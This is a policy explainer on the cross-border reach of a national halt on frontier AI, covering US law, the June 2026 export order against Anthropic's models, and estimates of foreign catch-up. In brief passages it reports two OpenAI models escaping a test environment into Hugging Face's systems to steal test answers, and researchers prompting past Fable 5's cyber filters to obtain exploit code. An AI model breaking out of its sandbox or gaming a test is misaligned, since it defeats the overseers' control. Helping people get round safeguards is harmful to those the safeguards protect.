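# Cross-border reach of a nationally triggered halt on frontier AI development

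## What a national halt is and where its legal force stops

A national halt is a government order that stops some or all frontier AI training, internal use, release or access within that government's legal reach. The frontier means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train them. A halt is triggered when officials conclude that carrying on is too dangerous, for example after finding that a model in testing can break into power grids. But a government can command only the people, companies and goods over which it has legal power, and frontier developers work in several countries. Leakage is restricted development that continues or grows outside the halting country, and the value of a national halt depends largely on how much leakage occurs.

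### Four things an order can stop

People who call for a halt often don't specify what would stop. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want AI "kill switches" have not made clear what the switch would shut off or who would pull it. A halt could apply to at least four things.

An order can stop training, the long computation that produces a new model. Such an order leaves every existing model in service, including the one that prompted it.

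A national halt can stop internal use, where a developer runs a model for its own staff before release, or without ever releasing it. This matters because developers use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. Internal use can also do harm directly. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. A ban on release would not have covered one of the two, which was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

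The third candidate is release, which covers both selling access to a model and publishing its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The two differ greatly under a halt because a developer can switch off a hosted service but cannot recall a downloaded file.

The narrowest order blocks certain users while the model keeps running for everyone else. The US Commerce Department issued one in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

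### Who is bound: an invented case

Suppose US government testers find that a new model from a San Francisco company can plan and carry out an attack on a hospital network without help. The government orders all four stops for this model and any other as strong. Three rivals are close behind. The first is a laboratory incorporated in London and owned by an American company. The second is an independent Paris company that has American customers and trains on American chips. The third, in Hangzhou, has no customers in the United States and publishes its weights.

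The order covers everything the San Francisco company does, and compliance has effects worldwide, since nobody in Paris can use a hosted model that the company has turned off. But the order binds only that company, while the finding concerned a capability that other developers may also reach. If the Hangzhou developer reaches it four months later, the hospital is as exposed as it was before the order.

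How much further Washington can go depends on the distinction in international law between making a rule and enforcing it. A state can often make rules about conduct abroad, but it can rarely send officers there to enforce them. American inspectors, for example, cannot enter a Hangzhou data centre without China's consent. An extraterritorial rule, one that a state applies to conduct or persons outside its territory, therefore works mostly through what the offender has within that state's reach, such as money in its banks or suppliers on its soil. States rely on several grounds for such rules, and the three rivals are not equally exposed to them.

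Territory is the firmest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what anyone does on its own soil. If a Paris company rents a data centre in Texas for its next training run, a US halt stops the run, but the company is free to start it again in France.

Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Many US rules bind "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, though the exact definition varies by rule. An American engineer in the Paris office is a US person. The London laboratory is a British company, but its owner is a US person, so the US government can order the owner to stop paying for the work. The halt binds the laboratory directly only if the rule covers foreign subsidiaries, and the British government may well object if it does.

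A state can also claim power over foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. Under competition law, for example, a country may act against a cartel that met abroad to fix prices if the country's consumers pay those prices. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a model trained in Hangzhou could attack a hospital in Ohio, but it is too broad because it would let every state regulate every frontier model. A halt would also usually rest on harm that has not happened yet, which is a weaker legal basis than a cartel's inflated prices.

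The United States also makes heavy use of another ground, control over goods that carry its technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export rules that cover certain chips, software and technical knowledge and can still apply after these leave the country. An export sends a controlled item out of the United States, by ship or by file transfer, as when a chip goes from California to Paris. A re-export sends the item from one foreign country to another, as when the Paris company sells that chip to a buyer in Hangzhou. A deemed export occurs when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If the San Francisco company shows such technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. This is the only ground that reaches the Hangzhou developer, and it does so only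 to the extent that the developer needs items containing American technology.

Finally, a state can set conditions on selling to its residents, which gives the European Union's AI rules much of their power over foreign developers. The Paris company might have to accept American terms, even on how it trains in France, to keep its American customers. If it gave up those customers, the terms would no longer bind it. The Hangzhou company has no American customers, though the US government could still forbid American cloud firms to host its weights.

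American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly shown that it meant the act to apply abroad. A statute under which "no person" may train a model above a certain size would therefore probably not bind a Paris company training a model in Paris, unless the drafters wrote in that it applies abroad.

### What US law offered in 2026

The year's main federal measure on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for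 up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of the development or release of models. The testers in the invented case could therefore discover the danger under this order but could not use it to halt development or release. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of these, export control, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same month.

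Internal use falls almost entirely outside the scheme. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, policy specialist Dave Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been running Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, is the bill that would grant the most direct power to shut down an AI system. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off users or shut the system down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobedience. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill would be of limited use for a halt on development. It contains no express power over training, and it covers only companies that offer the model to third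 parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, it would not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, unless the Secretary changes the definition by rule. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must also determine that an incident has occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a dangerous capability that testers find in time would not count. The Hugging Face break-in might not count either, since it began inside a test, though one can argue that the test ended when the models got out.

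The bill's reach abroad is also limited. A covered company does not have to be American, so the Paris company could qualify if it earned enough. But the drafters mentioned foreign territory only once, in a power to investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". A court that presumes domestic application could infer that Congress knew how to extend the law abroad and chose not to do so for shutdown orders. The Hangzhou developer is even less exposed, because the Office of Rep. Lieu has confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

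The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in early June, would instead require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. By Transformer's reading, nobody could force a company to follow the auditor's advice under the draft, but an aide to Trahan promised that the introduced bill would make companies follow it. With that change, an auditor's verdict could amount to a halt for one company. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a section that directs US agencies to form alliances with allied governments on research and technical standards, which falls well short of a joint power to halt development.

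Anthropic has gone back and forth on how much power the government should have. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would rise with a company's global annual revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A foreign developer with modest American sales could therefore still face a serious fine, if it had assets in the United States to collect from.

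A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this requirement might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted its head of federal affairs as saying that the company's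 newer ideas about pacing development were not yet ready to become policy language. The test is awkward for a halt because a judge would weigh the danger of a particular model, and a finding about a model in San Francisco would not by itself settle anything about one in Paris.

Only one of these proposals would plainly stop all training. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and to ban superintelligence permanently (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordination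 with allies and export controls, so that nobody builds such a system anywhere. The sponsors evidently do not expect the domestic ban to reach that far on its own.

### Why developers care about reach

Frontier developers' main stated reason for not stopping alone is that developers abroad could continue. In its June essay, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. It argued that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each must be able to check that the others have stopped. Checking is hard because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheats may take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what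 triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

There are reasons to discount this argument a little. A company that promises to stop once everybody else does gives up nothing until they do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that in February it had dropped a pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company's motives don't determine whether its argument is sound, but the argument concerns one company stopping by itself, not a national halt. A US halt would stop Anthropic, OpenAI and their American rivals together, removing the competitor each of them has most reason to fear. Foreign competitors would remain, and how much they matter depends on how far behind they are.

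By late July, people well beyond Anthropic wanted some way to slow down. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, was signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. A week later, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) put the count above 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Like Anthropic, the signers argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow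 down alone. That pressure does not prevent every pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own training.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, disputes that self-improving AI systems would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If it is right, there is much less to halt. It also argues that a global pause is unworkable because every government and every firm in the industry would have to comply, rival states would not let one another inspect their most advanced hardware and software, and nobody could enforce the deal against a large state that broke it. Universal compliance seems unnecessary, given how few developers are anywhere near the frontier. The objection about large states is harder to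 answer, and the same problem arises in Hangzhou in the invented case.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) accepts the danger but considers a global pause out of reach without Beijing, and he notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's essay. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, is more hopeful. In comments collected by Mowshowitz, he suggested that a pause could begin with just the United States and China, since other countries would follow them. Even that would depend on China, the country over which American law has the least hold.

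## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's frontier models out of use worldwide within hours by sending the company a single letter. It was the first real test of how far one government's order can reach in frontier AI. But a halt on development would have to stop far more than the letter did, and the letter's legal basis was doubtful.

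### The eighteen-day shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

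Accounts of what came next conflict. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

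The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening.

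Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under restriction, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

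Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The capability that worried officials therefore returned to service with a stronger safeguard. The company also committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

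### How an "is informed" letter works

US export control normally works from a public list. Each controlled item has a classification number, and an exporter looks up the number and the destination to see whether a sale needs a licence. Adding an item to the list usually takes a published rule, often with a period for public comment. BIS can bypass this process by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately.

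Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

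HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists four kinds of transaction for which Anthropic needed a licence: sending the models out of the United States, moving them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export). Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a French engineer with a green card could have kept working with the models.

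Anthropic needed an individual licence, requested through a BIS website, to continue any of these transactions, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it continued without one. That procedure suits a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers but was impractical for a service with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

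BIS had used such letters for years, mostly on chips, and sent some to Nvidia about sales to China as recently as 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), they often precede broader public restrictions. But the earlier letters concerned particular buyers or countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for one covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

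The procedure is fast partly because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. This is a great advantage for a government that wants to stop something the same evening, though it also means that very few officials have to be convinced by the evidence.

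### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difficulty as foreigners gaining access to a capability without possessing the technology. Export law covers things that someone sends, carries or reveals. If a foreigner's use of the model involves none of these acts, Commerce had no power to require a licence for it.

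Three days after the order, before its text was public, the law professor Rozenshtein wrote on the legal site Lawfare that the government's authority was plausible, though much more so for some parts of the order than for others. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would bind only the foreign employees who handle them. Some of the model's answers might also count, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code could be such information. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To block every request from foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers. Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that remote use is itself an export.

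Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, whose author had seen the letter, is more sceptical. Its argument depends on the meaning of "release", because there is no deemed export without one. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

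Commerce could answer that asking a model enough questions does reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. An engineer can work back from object code to the source code with some labour, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is imperfect, since distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering. But even if it fails, distillation takes huge numbers of queries, so the risk would justify restricting mass querying but hardly cutting off a Canadian lawyer.

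The essay also rejects the theory about dangerous answers, at least as a defence of this order. Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not mention any kind of output, or any controlled item that such output would help someone build.

BIS's own advisory opinions also cast doubt on its power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on its website when the letter went out. Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January and which would give BIS power over remote access. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes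 pass a law to remove doubt.

The order also had a procedural problem. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology, and what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but that answers the first question only if the military intelligence ground was enough by itself to justify Commerce's letter. That ground concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied worldwide.

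Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the judge much less to decide.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary users, but their case is much weaker for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Even the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. This distinction matters for a halt because those employees build the next model. An order confined to them would have a firm legal basis and would disrupt development more than a ban on customers would, but Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

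The regulations contain a classification made for model weights, 4E091, which would have been the obvious basis for such an order, but Commerce did not use it. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay both go through the letter's legal grounds, and neither lists it. The classification came in with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Harvard essay and Rozenshtein both describe as rescinded. But Pillsbury (2026) reports a decision of 12 May 2026 in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Commerce had only announced a plan to rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The control on weights was therefore still law a month before the letter to Anthropic.

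Enforcing 4E091 would not have kept foreign customers away from Fable 5, because its weights never left the country. The control also does not cover weights that a developer has published. A government preparing a halt would still want it enforced, because it could stop a developer from sending unpublished weights abroad. For dangerous capabilities in general, Mayer Brown suggests a public control in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet classified. Every developer could then see which technical thresholds the government cares about.

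### What the order left running

The order restricted access to two models of one company. It did not require Anthropic to stop training, and export law is badly suited to stopping it, since an American team that trains a model in California transfers nothing to a foreigner. The order also did not restrict Americans. Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models, and so could its American customers if the company had been able to tell them apart from other customers.

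The total shutdown was therefore a side effect of poor record-keeping, and it may not happen again. HSF Kramer noted that during those weeks Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply. With such data, a company could respond to a second letter by cutting off only foreigners. The model would then keep running in the United States, where it could still do whatever had alarmed the government.

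Other developers' models also stayed in service. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on several models and reported that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although many independent security experts took its side. If Anthropic is right, the behaviour that prompted the order was already available from a Chinese model outside the order's reach, which makes this a real instance of the Hangzhou developer problem. Officials could reply that they feared what else the bypass might allow, and that Mythos 5 is far better at attacking software than Kimi K2.7.

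The dispute reflects a choice that anyone designing a trigger has to make, between an incremental-risk standard and a capability-based one (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Under an incremental-risk standard, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. This keeps restrictions rare, but officials need current knowledge of every rival model in the world, and they may act too late, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. A capability-based standard depends only on what the model can do. It is easier to administer but would catch nearly every frontier model. Anthropic raised this objection in its statement of 12 June, saying that the government's standard, if applied to the whole industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

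For most critics that was a reason to reject the standard. A national halt would have to adopt something like it deliberately and apply it to every developer. The June order applied only to Anthropic, which was already in open conflict with the administration over military uses of its models. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Kessler insisted that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Commerce published no such assessment with it, so foreign governments had little reason to treat the order as a finding about AI that should concern them too.

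### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder restriction in the same month. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

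OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organizations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The White House cleared a general release after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). The limited phase was to last about two weeks, slightly less than Anthropic's shutdown.

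The request was not made under any statute, so nobody had to decide whether remote access is an export. It also applied regardless of nationality, so an American bank outside the approved group had to wait just as a German one did. In that respect it was closer to a halt on release than the formal order against Anthropic was. It also took effect before the public had access to the model.

It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. The request became public 13 days after Anthropic received its letter, and Kessler later warned in Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers who stay out of the voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this. Fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, since Axios' source said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But a request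 of this kind works only on a developer that has something to lose by refusing the US government. The independent Paris company in the invented case might comply to keep its American customers and chips, while the Hangzhou developer could ignore the request.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign users and governments lost access to the models without any say in the decision. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss of Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the partial return of 26 June, it described the approved users as US organizations. Four days later, it was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

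The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to the trade-press report that HEAL Security republished. The complete shutdown met this demand better than the compromise that ended it, because while both models were off for everyone, American and Belgian hospitals were in the same position. After 26 June, named American organizations had a tool for finding weaknesses in their software that their European counterparts lacked. A halt that binds the home country's companies and users as strictly as foreigners would be easier to defend in Brussels than an order that treats people differently by nationality.

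The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to look for suppliers whose service the US government cannot halt. HSF Kramer asked whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI at all if a sudden policy change can end their access. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) noted reports that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

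The Congressional Research Service gives no figures on how many customers moved to Chinese or European models. A shift would be hard to detect because the shutdown lasted only 18 days, Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and most customers could wait. A halt of a year or more would leave customers with ageing American models while foreign ones improved. Those who switched would help pay for the training that the halt was meant to prevent.

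## Estimating how far foreign developers would get

How far foreign developers could get during a halt depends on how far behind they start and how fast they progress while the leaders are halted. Published tests give officials a fair idea of the starting gap. The speed of progress is much harder to estimate, and it is the main source of disagreement over whether one country should halt alone.

### Who would carry on

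The drafters of a US halt would need to list the developers within about a year of the frontier that the order does not bind through territory or nationality. In late 2026 nearly all of them are Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives a timeline of key open-weight releases, and every entry for 2026 comes from one of two Chinese companies, Zhipu (the GLM models) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Lambert also names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the main publishers of open weights, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, mentions a strong model from the phone maker Xiaomi. The French company Mistral last appears on Lambert's timeline in December 2023.

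Most public comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, which is only roughly a comparison between Chinese and American ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Amazon also publishes the weights of its Ergo model, and a US halt would stop Ergo's successor. These comparisons would omit a Chinese developer that kept its weights private, so officials would have to test its hosted service themselves.

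The estimate should be based on the fastest developer on the list. If Moonshot reaches the dangerous capability in four months and Xiaomi needs ten, the estimate should use four months.

### How far behind they are

Transformer reported in June that Neo Research, an independent AI safety group in Asia, had put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in both general capability and cyber risk. DeepSeek gave the same range in its technical report, which Willison quotes. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the gap at about eight months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, which was fixed in advance and included some that outsiders could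 not practise on, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

*How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so a government deciding on a halt should give private tests more weight.

Newer Chinese models have come closer. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted with earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month gap. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found that American models still led in hacking. In a simulated attack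 on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models were able to run code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

If a cyber finding triggers the halt, the relevant gap is this narrower one, between open-weight and frontier models on cyber capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at 4 to 7 months for models available by June, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a later model.

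The most recent general comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight release. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so the company was only about 52 days behind at launch. That lag was unusually short. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index.

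All these figures compare public releases, but a halt would freeze development at the level of the leading laboratories' internal models. Raschka points out that these laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best released one, a foreign developer would need about three months longer to catch up than the public figures imply, unless it also has a more advanced unreleased model.

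The lag also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A halt's designers need to know how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level, which can be shorter. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so 4.4 months of progress lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. But for open models it has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that pace, they would need log₂(1.74) × 3.9, or about 3.1 months, to catch up if closed models stopped improving.

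The evidence supports a starting gap of three to eight months for a US halt that began in December 2026. The lower figures apply to general ability measured on public tests, and the higher ones to hacking and to private tests.

### Each country's share of computing power

China's developers keep this close with far less hardware. The United States took 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on an Epoch AI study (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are informative because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to estimate a similar share for China, 11%, and assumes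 it will rise to about 15% by 2031.

Chinese officials and academics sometimes cite higher numbers for China. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%. His figures cover computing in general, which probably includes many ordinary servers of little use for training a frontier model.

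China would struggle to close the gap using its own chips during a halt. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

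National shares of computing power are only a rough guide to what one developer can do. Epoch AI notes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories. If a US halt gave China a chance to take the lead, the Chinese government could redirect chips from chatbots and shopping sites to one or two developers. Those developers could then speed up considerably, even if the country acquired no more chips.

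### A simple catch-up formula

Let L be the number of months that a foreign developer needs, at its normal pace, to reach the frontier as the halt froze it. Let s be the developer's speed during the halt relative to normal, so that s = 0.5 means half speed. Let D be the length of the halt in months. During the halt the developer makes sD months of normal progress and spends L of them catching up, so it ends

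sD − L

months beyond the frozen frontier. A negative result means that it is still behind.

If a foreign developer is six months behind when a twelve-month halt begins and continues at normal speed, it finishes 12 − 6 = 6 months ahead. At half speed, it makes six months of progress and finishes level. At quarter speed, it makes three months of progress and finishes three months behind. The table also includes a smaller and a larger gap for the same halt.

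| Speed during the halt | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| s = 0.5 | 3 months ahead | level | 2 months behind |
| s = 0.25 | level | 3 months behind | 5 months behind |

Rearranging the formula gives L/s as the number of months until the developer catches up. This time matters most if the capability itself is dangerous, because once it has passed, someone outside the halt has the capability too. With L = 6, catching up takes six months at normal speed and two years at quarter speed.

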